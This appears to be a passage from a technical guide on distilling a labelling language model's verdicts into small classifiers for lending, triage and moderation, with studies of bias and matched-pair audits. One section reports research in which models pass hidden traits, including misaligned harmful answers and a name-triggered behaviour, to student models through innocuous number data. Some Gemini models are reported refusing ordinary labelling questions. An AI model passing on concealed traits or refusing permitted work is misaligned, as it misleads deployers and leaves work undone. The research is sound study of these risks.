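|---|---:|---:|
| Young, flagged | 40% | 45% |
| Young, not flagged | 60% | 55% |
| Older, flagged | 60% | 55% |
| Older, not flagged | 60% | 65% |

The small model penalises young applicants from flagged neighbourhoods less than the labelling model did, but it also penalises young applicants from elsewhere and older applicants from flagged neighbourhoods. At a threshold of 0.58, it would refuse everyone in these last two groups, although the labelling model approved them as often as older applicants from elsewhere.

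A limited model also smooths away rare cases. In triage, a language model may correctly mark a patient with jaw pain and no chest pain as urgent, because this can be a sign of a heart attack. If only a handful of the training cases look like this, a small model can score jaw pain as a minor complaint with almost no increase in its average penalty. The same smoothing removes occasional mistakes by the labelling model, which helps to explain how the classifiers in *RED-CT* could be more accurate than the labels they learned from. Overall accuracy hardly shows whether smoothing has removed mistakes or justified exceptions.

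A flexible model, such as a large tree ensemble or a text encoder, can learn both the exceptions and the labelling model's quirks. For example, it can learn to judge messages more harshly when they contain a particular slang word. If it has too little data for its size, it also memorises random errors. A tree that grows until each final branch holds a single training case repeats every wrong label it was given, because no similar cases share the branch to offset the error. Requiring more cases in each branch removes much of the random error, but not a quirk that recurs in every similar case.

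### Groups of unequal size

When one group is much smaller than the other, it contributes less to the training loss, so the small model tends to fit it less closely. Suppose irregular income is a warning sign in the large group but normal and harmless in the small one. A labelling model that reads the whole file may allow for this. A small model with one weight for irregular income will settle close to the value that suits the large group.

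Less bias can also pass through a proxy when the affected group is smaller. If group B makes up 10% of the applicants in the loan example, and the flag is the only feature, the gap between the groups' average scores falls from 2.2 points to about 1.0. Group A then makes up 69% of the flagged applicants, and its flagged members receive lower scores because of the labelling model's errors about group B applicants who share the flag. A threshold between the scores for flagged and unflagged applicants would still approve 80% of A and 20% of B.

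Theory on this point comes mostly from the reverse setting, in which a weak model labels data for a stronger one. *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen Under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2026) analyses a weak model that learns from a small labelled dataset and then labels a large pool of new cases. The strong model trains on these machine-made labels, called pseudo-labels. The data contain a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds for most cases but does not determine the answer. In the paper's example, the task is to tell cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. The minority consists of the animals in unusual places.

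If the minority's share is the same in the weak model's data and in the pool, the strong model provably ends up better than the weak one, given enough pseudo-labels. If the shares differ, the strong model can end up worse, however many pseudo-labels there are. This can happen, for instance, when the minority makes up 40% of the weak model's data and 10% of the pool, if the groups are far enough apart. When the two models represent the groups in very different ways, the harm grows with the square of the difference between the shares.

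Balancing the pool the weak model labels can therefore backfire. In tests on three sets of photographs, weak models were trained on lopsided data, and the minority's share of the pool was then raised to one half. The strong model's advantage on the worst-served group fell for 7 or 8 of the 10 pairs of models on each set. A weak model that has seen few minority cases labels them badly, and a balanced pool contains more of those bad labels.

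The theory does not directly apply to a language model that labels data for a logistic regression. It assumes that the strong model starts with better features than its weak teacher and that the teacher errs because it had too little data, whereas a language model may have a persistent bias against a group. In the loan example, no mix of applicants would correct the 20% false refusal rate in group B if group is an input to the small model. Liu and colleagues cite five studies in which distilling strong models into weaker ones harmed minority groups. A deployer can reasonably label extra cases from a small group so that the small model fits that group better, but should first use the reference set to check that the labelling model is accurate for the group.

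### Traits passed through unrelated data

All the errors described so far are present in the labels, where a reference set can reveal them. But a student model can also pick up a trait from data that have no meaningful connection with it, which Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed everything except numbers and punctuation and trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the results. Asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. In another experiment, a copy of GPT-4.1 trained on numbers from a model that had learned to write insecure code gave harmful answers, such as calls for violence, to about 10% of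 neutral questions.

They also prove a theorem that helps to explain the effect. It applies when the teacher and student start with identical weights and training then changes the teacher's weights slightly. If the student takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, its weights move at least partly in the same direction as the teacher's did or, in rare cases, neither towards nor away from that direction. The student therefore tends to become more like the teacher in all respects, including those unrelated to the training data.

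The theorem requires a shared starting point, and in the same study traits did not pass reliably between different models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began from the same weights. Later work has loosened this condition. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small open models that differed in their starting weights, the order or content of their training data, their size or their design. They compared each student with control students that had learned from a teacher without the trait. With number sequences as the training data, some transfer occurred under every condition, but it was much stronger within a single model:

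| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, student-teacher pairs built from the same model had no consistent advantage. Transfer therefore does not require a shared starting model, although sharing one makes a large difference when the student sees only the teacher's finished output. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (November 2026) similarly concludes that the effect is strongest with a shared base model, and that there is decent evidence of weaker transfer between different ones. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers the explanation that a trait corresponds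 to a direction in the model's internal activity, and that part of this direction is specific to the model.

Part of the signal lies in how often each number occurs. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random in the same proportions, 40–92% of the effect remained in the Pythia models, but only 5–36% in the OLMo models. Their study has limits. The traits were mostly preferences for animals, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's command of language.

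A student model can also inherit traits that resemble discrimination. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then trained a student, built from the same base model, on number sequences the teacher had generated, which contained no names or French. The student answered in French for 23.5% of the prompts with female names and for none of those with male names. A rule that treats people differently by apparent gender can therefore pass partially to a student through data that would not look suspicious to a reviewer.

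Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Learning Through Noise*, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The networks had one set of outputs for digits and a second set with no assigned meaning. The student learned only to match the teacher's second set of outputs on random noise, yet afterwards it could recognise digits. Its internal layers did not need to be the same as the teacher's, but its output layers had to match closely. When the student's digit output was freshly randomised, its accuracy stayed at chance. Students that were too narrow could not copy the teacher's signals, while students that were too wide mostly memorised the noise.

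A logistic regression has no hidden layers in which a second skill could form, and its only output is the one that the labels train. With the usual penalty on large weights, it also has a single best set of weights for a given dataset, so its starting point does not affect the result. A tree ensemble has no starting weights. The labelling model's other traits can reach either kind of model only by changing the verdicts, which makes them ordinary label errors. For example, a hidden bias against a neighbourhood would appear as extra refusals for people who live there, which the deployer can find by comparing verdicts with the reference set.

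The risk is more realistic when the small model is also a language model, especially one from the same family as the labelling model, as when a large Llama model labels data for a smaller one. The experiments above give little idea of how large the risk is, because their students learned from long sequences or many outputs per case, whereas a classifier usually learns from one label per case. In *Beyond Owls*, a student trained on the teacher's probabilities learned to predict the outputs of an arbitrary mathematical function, but a student trained on the teacher's finished text learned only the answer format. Choosing a small model from a different family and training it on hard labels rather than probabilities should therefore reduce the risk of passing on hidden traits, but not remove it.

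## Testing the labelling model on matched loan and patient files

Because a small model learns the labelling model's systematic errors, a deployer should look for those errors before collecting labels in bulk. A matched-pair test is an easy way to start because the tester doesn't need to know the correct decisions. The tester gives the labelling model two versions of a case that differ only in a trait or a proxy for one, such as the applicant's name or neighbourhood, and counts how often the decision changes. Economists have long tested employers this way by sending them identical CVs under different names.

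### How the test works

The tester draws real files from the cases that the deployer plans to label and writes a second version of each, changing only one detail. The tester sends each version to the labelling model in a separate request, with the prompt and settings that the deployer will use for labelling, and then sorts the pairs by their two verdicts.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, ran this test on 1,500 pairs of synthetic mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan and county, but one had a name common among White Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. The table shows the decisions of Google's Gemma 3 12B. The paper reports the two small counts, and the two large ones follow from its approval rates.

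| | Black name approved | Black name refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| White name approved | 397 | 12 |
| White name refused | 10 | 1,081 |

Only the 22 pairs with different verdicts carry information about bias. McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the name made no difference. Each of the 22 pairs would then be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and 22 tosses produce a split of 12 to 10 or worse 83% of the time. The result is therefore no evidence of bias. To count as significant at the usual 5% level, the split would have had to be at least 17 to 5. When there are many such pairs, the tester can use a shortcut. If b and c are the two counts, a split is significant when

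(b − c)² / (b + c) > 3.84

The same counts give a flip rate, (b + c)/n, and a gap, (b − c)/n, where n is the number of pairs. Here the flip rate is 1.5% and the gap is 0.13 percentage points. Flips that balance out act much like random error, but a gap is a systematic error. A small overall gap can still hide larger gaps within groups of cases. If a labelling model penalised Black names among low earners and favoured them among high earners, the two effects could cancel out, but a small model that uses income could learn both. The tester should therefore compare the counts within each main kind of case as well as overall.

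For an 80% chance of detecting a gap g when the flip rate is f, the tester needs roughly 8f/g² matched pairs. With a flip rate of 5%, that means about 1,000 pairs to detect a gap of 2 percentage points and 4,000 to detect a gap of 1 point.

Language models also change their answers when nothing in the file has changed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites measurements of a clinical agent that acted differently in 8.7% of repeated runs, and in 17.9% when the decision involved controlled drugs. Chance flips are equally likely in either direction, so they do not create a gap, but they raise the flip rate and the number of pairs needed to detect one. Sending some files twice unchanged shows how much of the flip rate is due to chance.

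A matched-pair test cannot show which verdict was right, and it can miss errors that depend on more than the altered detail. For example, if a labelling model misreads statements by people writing in a second language, swapping the names on those statements will not reveal the error. The deployer still needs a reference set to compare false refusal rates between groups.

### Mortgage applications

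A loan file can indicate an applicant's race through the neighbourhood without stating it. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this using real home loan applications that American lenders had refused in 2023. Each came from a census tract, an area of a few thousand people, where at least half of the residents were Black, at least half were Hispanic or at least 30% were Asian. The researchers made a second version of each application by substituting a mostly White tract in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. This gave them 8,373 matched pairs from five states. The applicant's income, debts, loan amount and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's value) stayed the same. The only two lines that changed were the tract's income relative to the metropolitan area and the minority share of its population.

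Four open models judged both versions under four prompts, producing 267,936 verdicts. The first prompt contained no instruction about bias. The other three instructed the model, respectively, to ignore the neighbourhood, to obey fair-lending law, and to act as an examiner for whom any influence of neighbourhood demographics was illegal discrimination. The table shows how much more often each model refused the minority-tract version, in percentage points, averaged over 15 combinations of state and group.

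| Model | No instruction | Ignore the neighbourhood | Obey the law | Act as examiner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 14.1 |
| Llama Open Finance 8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

Llama 3.1 had the largest gap, 20.6 points. It refused about 55% of applications from Hispanic tracts in New York but only 34% of the same applications when the tract was mostly White. Without an anti-bias instruction, Llama 3.1 had a significant gap in all 15 combinations, while Mistral had only two significant gaps, both small.

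No instruction helped every model. Telling the model to ignore the neighbourhood more than halved the gap for Llama 3.1, hardly changed it for the finance version, and slightly widened it for Qwen. The examiner role widened the gap for three of the four models. The tests used a chat format that most of these models were not trained on, which may have weakened the instructions. Even so, a deployer that adds such an instruction should run the matched-pair test again to measure its effect.

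The models also had to choose reasons for each refusal from the nine codes that American lenders report. When a model refused both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the minority-tract version. This was true even of Mistral, whose decisions barely differed between the two versions. For Hispanic tracts in New York, Mistral gave "Other" as a reason in 51% of these refusals, compared with 8% for the same applicants in White tracts. In several states, the finance version of Llama cited credit history more often for minority tracts, although the files contained no credit history.

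Anti-bias instructions made the use of "Other" as a reason for refusal more unequal. With no instruction, models chose it significantly more often for minority tracts in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group. When they were told to obey fair-lending law, the number of such combinations rose to 35. Under that instruction, Qwen gave fewer reasons overall for applications from Black tracts in Illinois, but used "Other" in 68% of refusals, compared with 42% for the White versions.

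A small model trained only on verdicts cannot inherit these differences in the reasons. It could learn most of the gap in Llama 3.1's verdicts if its features included the neighbourhood or a close proxy, but almost no gap from Mistral's. The reasons matter if the deployer also uses them as labels, for example to produce the specific explanations that American law requires lenders to give refused applicants.

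The gaps are probably larger than a lender would see in practice. The files had no credit score or savings, so the models had little other information to use. The prompt also stated the minority share as a number, which a lender could leave out. Incomes in the two tracts could differ by up to 10%, which may explain a small part of the effect. All four models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and three date from 2024, so their gaps are a poor guide to current large models.

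### Fair verdicts and hidden associations

The verdicts in Tripathy and Buckmann's table are even-handed, but the researchers also examined Gemma's internal activity. They measured the average difference in activity between the Black-name and White-name versions at each layer of the network. The difference grew from layer to layer, then almost vanished in the last one. They then amplified this difference and added it to the middle layers while Gemma processed 32 White-name applications it had approved. Nearly all the approvals became refusals. Adding differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect, so changing a name does not by itself explain the result.

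The effect was asymmetric. Pushing Black-name applications in the opposite direction did little in Gemma, while in Qwen2.5 14B they were the easier ones to flip. The researchers also produced a racial gap in Gemma's ordinary decisions by rewording the instructions without mentioning race, or by retraining a tiny part of the model. They conclude that regulators should not rely on outputs alone.

However, a logistic regression or tree ensemble trained only on the labelling model's outputs can inherit only what changes a label, so the verdicts matter more than the hidden associations. Soft labels, which record the model's confidence, could in principle show a difference that is absent from the verdicts, but Tripathy and Buckmann found no meaningful difference in Gemma's confidence either. The hidden associations are mainly a reason to repeat the matched-pair test whenever someone changes the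 prompt or fine-tunes the labelling model, because a fair result under one prompt may not hold under another.

### Emergency patients

In the best-known test on patient files, *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that described the patient differently. They asked about urgency, testing, treatment and mental health assessment. The models produced more than 1.7 million outputs, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026). *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the answers differed by race, housing, income and LGBTQIA+ identity without medical justification.

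A model that is biased on one question may not be biased on another. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) asked ten models four questions about 100 synthetic patients. The clearest differences between social groups were in referrals for mental health assessment, rather than in decisions about tests or endoscopy. The odds of such a referral were 1.63 times as high for Black homeless patients, and 1.49 times as high for low-income patients, as for patients with no social description. A hospital should therefore test its labelling model on the exact question the model will be used to answer.

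Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tested accuracy and bias in assigning patients to one of five triage levels. To test accuracy, they compared language models with conventional models trained on past triage decisions. The American data came from a single source, with 10,000 patients for training and later patients for testing. The Korean training set had only 689 patients, and the test patients came from a different hospital.

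| Method | Correct level, American data | Correct level, Korean data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 59% | 45% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 59% | 35% |
| BioBERT, a small text encoder | 68% | 48% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 57% | 52% |
| GPT-4o with 40 similar past cases | 68% | 72% |

The first two methods could not use the patient's written complaint, so the comparison is unfair to them. BioBERT could use it, and it matched GPT-4o's best result in the American data. A hospital with thousands of its own triage records may therefore gain little accuracy from a language model's labels. GPT-4o did better in the Korean data, which had few training cases, although the 72% is uncertain because the paper's separate error rates imply about 61%. Adding similar past cases to the prompt improved GPT-4o's accuracy in both datasets, and a deployer could do the same when labelling.

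To test for bias, Lee and colleagues made 12 versions of each of about 190 real patients, combining two sexes with six racial categories. Five of the seven models they tested assigned significantly different urgency levels by race. GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and White men with identical symptoms 3.05, where a lower number means more urgent. The differences mostly ran against the usual pattern of disadvantage in healthcare, and three models rated White men least urgent or tied for least urgent. Gemini 2.0 Flash and the reasoning model o3-mini showed no significant differences.

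Asking GPT-4o mini to reason step by step reduced the difference between these two groups from 0.66 to 0.23 of a level. But the same instruction lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the American data from 57% to 51%. The bias test did not include the most accurate method, which added similar past cases to the prompt, so its fairness is unknown.

Telling models to ignore irrelevant details did not prevent changes in triage either. Aljohani and colleagues gave ten open models 352 children's emergency records, with and without one added line about a matter such as race, insurance or housing. The prompt listed these as invalid grounds for choosing a triage level. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B changed its level in 16% of cases, and a version the researchers fine-tuned on nurses' triage levels changed it in 5%. Larger models and medical models were not consistently more stable. These figures include changes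 to both more urgent and less urgent levels. Some changes may be reactions to any extra line, because the comparison records had none. Adding a neutral line, such as one about a hobby, would have made a better comparison.

### Tests that found little or no difference

Several careful tests have found almost no bias. Young and Matthews gave 17 models pain cases with patients of four racial identities and two sexes, either stating the patient's identity or suggesting it with a name. They tested some models in more than one configuration, for example with reasoning on and off. In the main comparison, none of the 1,386 differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and ratings of pain severity were equal to within one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids was weaker because their first, smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage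 points.

The choice of model and settings affected the recommendations far more than the patient's identity did. The share of responses recommending the high opioid dose for the same White male patient ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and settings. A hospital could therefore choose a labelling model with no racial gap and still get labels that are far too cautious or too generous for everyone.

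Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 12 fictional profiles each for hiring, lending and triage, and gave every profile 40 names suggesting different races and genders. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Loan applicants with Black names scored 0.045 points higher than those with White names on a five-point scale, and the difference in triage was 0.003. The tests in which models ranked several applicants were less precise, and could have missed a modest bias in lending or triage. No matched-pair test on loan or patient files seems to have been published for the flagship models released in autumn 2026, so a deployer that labels with one of them will have to run its own.

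In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between two people in 24 situations, including a mortgage application and medical triage. The documents were synthetic, and every pair appeared twice, the second time with the gender or ethnicity labels swapped. When being chosen was a benefit, the models picked women 56.4% of the time. This preference was significant in every such situation except the two medical ones, triage and organ transplants. Most models showed no significant difference by ethnicity, and the difference for all models combined was extremely small. When being chosen was a harm, such as eviction, choices were close to even for both gender and ethnicity.

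### Why the results differ

The two mortgage studies show how much a test's result depends on which detail the tester changes. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap when Agarwal and colleagues changed the neighbourhood, but no gap when Tripathy and Buckmann changed the name. Only the name test also included a credit score, and a model with better evidence may rely less on the neighbourhood. Either way, a lender cannot infer from a test on names that a model ignores neighbourhoods. Free text adds further signals, such as dialect.

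The format of the question also affects the answer. In the gender test where selection was a benefit, Rozado's models chose whichever person came first 57.2% of the time, a slightly stronger preference than the one for women. Vohra and Ravikiran also found an advantage for the first position when models ranked four applicants. Models can also recognise a side-by-side comparison as a test. When asked afterwards to explain the purpose of a request in their own words, the models described 89% of requests to rank one profile under four names as fairness tests, but none of the requests that contained a single profile. Labelling usually involves one case at a time, so the test should also present cases one at a time.

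Small design mistakes can make a test show bias that does not exist. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiments, the schedule happened to give Black names weaker job applications, which looked like a penalty of 0.32 points. When they compared names on the same applications, the penalty shrank to 0.01. They also added known differences to the data to see what their method could detect. It measured a difference of 0.50 rank positions as 0.48, but could not reliably detect one of 0.10. A deployer can do the same by changing some verdicts to disfavour one group in a copy of its results and checking that the test detects the change.

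If a test reveals a gap, removing the personal detail from the files is more reliable than telling the labelling model to ignore it. When Rozado removed the line stating ethnicity, the small ethnic difference disappeared. Removing the gender line reduced the share of choices going to women only from 56.4% to 54.1%, probably because the names still revealed gender. In triage, some personal details are medically useful, so clinicians should decide what to remove. A hospital might delete names, race and insurance status but keep sex, which affects the likely causes of abdominal pain. It would then run the matched-pair test on sex and ask clinicians whether each changed verdict makes medical sense.

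## Testing the labelling model on language, for content moderation

The wording of a message reveals a good deal about who wrote it. Speakers of African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, may leave out "is" ("she late") or use a double negative ("I ain't seen nobody"), and a labelling model can infer the writer's likely race from these features. A hospital can delete a patient's name and race from a triage file before labelling it, but a moderation team cannot delete the wording of a message, because the model needs it to decide whether the message is a threat.

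Matched pairs are harder to write for dialect than for loan files, where a tester can swap the name and know that nothing else has changed. To test dialect, someone has to rewrite the whole message and judge whether both versions mean the same thing and are equally rude. Software could convert every message into standard English before labelling, but it might soften a threat or lose a joke.

### Names and dialect

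Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models from nine organisations on both names and dialect. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The audit ran from January to March 2026 and collected more than 4 million judgments.

In the names test, the models read 211 short introductions, such as one by someone who likes routine and quiet moments at home. Each introduction appeared with a White name and with a Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arab one. The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the writer, for example whether they were intelligent, aggressive or hireable. The gap is the share of yes answers for the minority name minus the share for the White name.

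Most gaps were small. Black names raised the share of "aggressive" verdicts by 1.2 percentage points and lowered the share of "self-disciplined" verdicts by 6.0 points. Only 116 of the 2,964 combinations of model, question and group showed a significant gap after correction for the number of tests. Törnberg also cites as evidence that 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive. But the models were all given the same introductions and were probably trained on similar data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 19 independent experiments would be.

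All 19 models rated people with Arab names and people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, by an average of 7.6 and 3.1 points respectively. Studies that send employers matched applications have found the opposite bias. Törnberg suggests that developers trained the models to avoid name discrimination in hiring, which is easy to spot, and overcorrected. The audit did not examine how the developers trained the models, so this explanation is a guess.

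For the dialect test, Törnberg prepared 15 introductions and 20 messages expressing frustration or confrontation, each in Standard American English and in African American English. The African American English versions had the same content but used grammatical features from a list of nine. The table compares the average gaps with those for Black names, in percentage points. A dash means there is no comparable published figure.

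| Verdict | Dialect gap | Models with a gap in this direction | Gap for Black names |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Professional tone | −77.4 | 19 of 19 | −0.9 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 | 19 of 19 | −2.0 |
| Hireable | −30.5 | 19 of 19 | +3.1 |
| Self-disciplined | −14.8 | 16 of 19 | −6.0 |
| Angry | +15.3 | 19 of 19 | – |
| Toxic | +9.1 | 18 of 19 | – |

A team that tested only names would conclude that these models slightly favour Black job applicants, although the same models heavily penalise the dialect. The gaps are largest for judgments about style. A platform with a rule against "unprofessional" language should therefore expect more dialect bias in its labels than one with a rule against threats. The gap for professional tone ranged from 14.5 to 98.8 points across the models.

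The dialect gaps may be somewhat exaggerated. Applying a list of dialect features to a text can put more of them into one sentence than a speaker would use. The models also received texts in batches of ten that mixed the two dialects, and the contrast may have affected their verdicts. The toxicity figures for individual models are rough because they are based on only 20 pairs of messages.

Three Gemini models returned only 75–80% of the dialect verdicts, mainly because they refused questions about negative traits. Törnberg saw no sign that refusals depended on dialect. But in moderation, each refusal leaves a message without a label, and the refused messages may be the abusive ones that the small model most needs to learn from.

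### What a small human-labelled sample can miss

Teams usually check a labelling model by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a few hundred messages. Törnberg argues that this is unlikely to reveal such biases. Suppose a team checks 500 harmless messages, of which 50 are in African American English, and the model wrongly flags 19% of those 50 but only 10% of the others. The model agrees with the human labels on 89.1% of the messages, compared with 90% if there were no dialect gap. In a sample of this size, chance moves the figure by about 1.3 points. Comparing error rates for the two groups would help, but with only 50 messages in African American English, the team would detect the gap about half the time at best.

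If the human labellers share the labelling model's bias, a larger sample will not reveal it, because both will wrongly flag the same harmless dialect messages.

Checking only the total amount of abuse can be even more misleading. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three open 7-billion-parameter models on tweets. People had labelled 43.0% of a sample of 500 tweets as hateful, and the model Zephyr also labelled 43.0% as hateful. But Zephyr missed about 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 harmless ones, so the errors cancelled out in the total.

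### Models that report too much or too little abuse

Whether a model labels too much or too little text as abusive seems to depend on how its developers trained it. Safety-focused training on human preferences apparently made GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat label too much, while Kath and colleagues cite research that says Flan-T5 and OPT-IML label too little because their training examples were mostly not abusive.

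In Kotte's results, more preference training does not always lead to more flagging. The table shows each model's error rates with a plain prompt.

| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Non-hateful tweets flagged | Offensive tweets missed | Inoffensive tweets flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 26.3% | 18.1% |

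Zephyr missed most of the offensive tweets, even though its developers relied heavily on preference training. Kotte describes both patterns as social-desirability bias, where a model gives the answer that seems more proper instead of the more accurate one. A model may label too few tweets offensive because the label itself is ugly, or too many because leaving abuse unlabelled could look like tolerating it. The three models differ in too many ways to show which part of their training was responsible. A team therefore has to measure whether its own labelling model flags too many or too few posts under its own rule.

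Abuse is much rarer in real traffic than in these samples, so false alarms matter more. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 messages are offensive. At the rates in the table, Zephyr would catch about 3 of them and wrongly flag 31 harmless messages, while Mistral would catch 7 and wrongly flag 163. A small model using Mistral's labels would be trained on more than 20 false examples of offensive language for every true one.

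A model that misses a lot of abuse can still wrongly flag harmless messages about certain groups. *Guardians of Discourse* (2024) found that models tended to make mistakes on text about race, gender and sexual orientation. Flan-T5 wrongly flagged such text most often, although it is one of the models that flag too little abuse overall.

Changing the prompt does not reliably fix these errors. When Kotte let the models reason briefly before answering, Zephyr missed 20.2% of hateful tweets instead of 31.6%, but the other two missed slightly more. Kath and colleagues cite work in which the same model judged an indirectly abusive sentence harmful under one prompt and neutral under another. More preference training does not reliably fix the errors either. *Aligning to What?* (2025) trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral on human feedback and concluded that such methods are inadequate for reducing bias.

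### Political lean

Models can also make political opinions look milder than they are. Kotte gave the same three models 280 tweets about abortion. Human labellers had marked 67.5% of the tweets as opposing abortion, but Zephyr marked only 27.9% that way, and Mistral and Qwen2.5 each marked 43.9%. All three labelled too many tweets as neutral. The closest any prompt came to the human figure was 53.9%, and an instruction stressing safety and fairness lowered Mistral's figure to 37.1%.

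Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection*, asked GPT-3.5 to classify news articles as left, right or centre. It labelled left-leaning articles "center" more often than right-leaning ones, as if left-wing views were the neutral position. In one of the two collections, it gave that label to 60.5% of the left-leaning articles. On some topics, the pattern was reversed.

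Lin and colleagues assume that these errors come from political bias and not from a general inability to do the task. This is doubtful, because the model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 26.2% out of a possible 100% on that collection. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, and Kath and colleagues report that different labelling models lean in different directions. A political lean matters most for rules on subjects such as extremism or misinformation. A team can test for it by giving the model the same insult aimed at each party and its supporters, then comparing the labels.

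### Languages with little training data

Language models are trained on far more English than most other languages, and their labels can be much worse for text in those languages. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, collected 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube and had 17 models classify them by type of abuse. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite often had F1 scores below 45%. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones, although all 17 are old by current standards.

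The researchers also told the models to label comments as if they were a person with a given identity, such as a woman or a man, and found that this could change the verdict on the same comment. Kath and colleagues report that asking a model to act as an expert moderator can improve accuracy. But a team that gives a model a role should check that the role does not change verdicts for the wrong reasons.

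*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) compared five open moderation systems with native speakers in 11 languages. Two of its authors work for a company that sells safety software. The harmless test cases resembled hate speech on the surface, for example by quoting a hateful remark to object to it. The hateful cases contained no slurs or swearing. The table shows some results for Qwen3Guard 8B, a language model built to detect unsafe content. The last two columns show how well the model and individual native speakers told the two kinds of case apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

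| Language | Harmless cases flagged | Hateful cases missed | Model | Native speakers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The model misses most of the hate aimed at Hindi speakers, but a team that looked only at false alarms would not notice, because the model raises the fewest in Hindi. A larger model does not necessarily help. The smallest Qwen3Guard scored 0.73 in English and 0.54 in Hindi, and the larger version improved only the English result. These systems were designed to check requests to chatbots, not to moderate posts, so a general-purpose labelling model may do better. Even so, a good result in English does not show that a model can label Arabic or Hindi.

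### Human labellers

People, the main alternative to a language model, also make biased labels. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets labelled by online workers, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. The more a tweet's vocabulary resembled African American English, the more likely workers were to label it offensive or abusive, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.36.

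The researchers then trained a small neural network on the labels from the first collection. Among tweets that the workers had not labelled offensive, it wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in English typical of White Americans. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on African American English, at 94.3% compared with 87.5%. This was possible because the workers had labelled nearly nine in ten of those tweets offensive, so errors on the rest had little effect on the average. The collection's creators had searched for terms from a hate-speech database, which may partly explain that high share.

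In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of human-labelled tweets and found racial bias in all of them.

Sap, Card and colleagues asked new workers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, and 42.5% of the answers were yes. The figure fell to 33.1% when the instructions stated the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the writer's likely race. A team could add a similar note to a labelling model's prompt, but anti-bias instructions had mixed results on loan and patient files, which is a reason to test the effect first.

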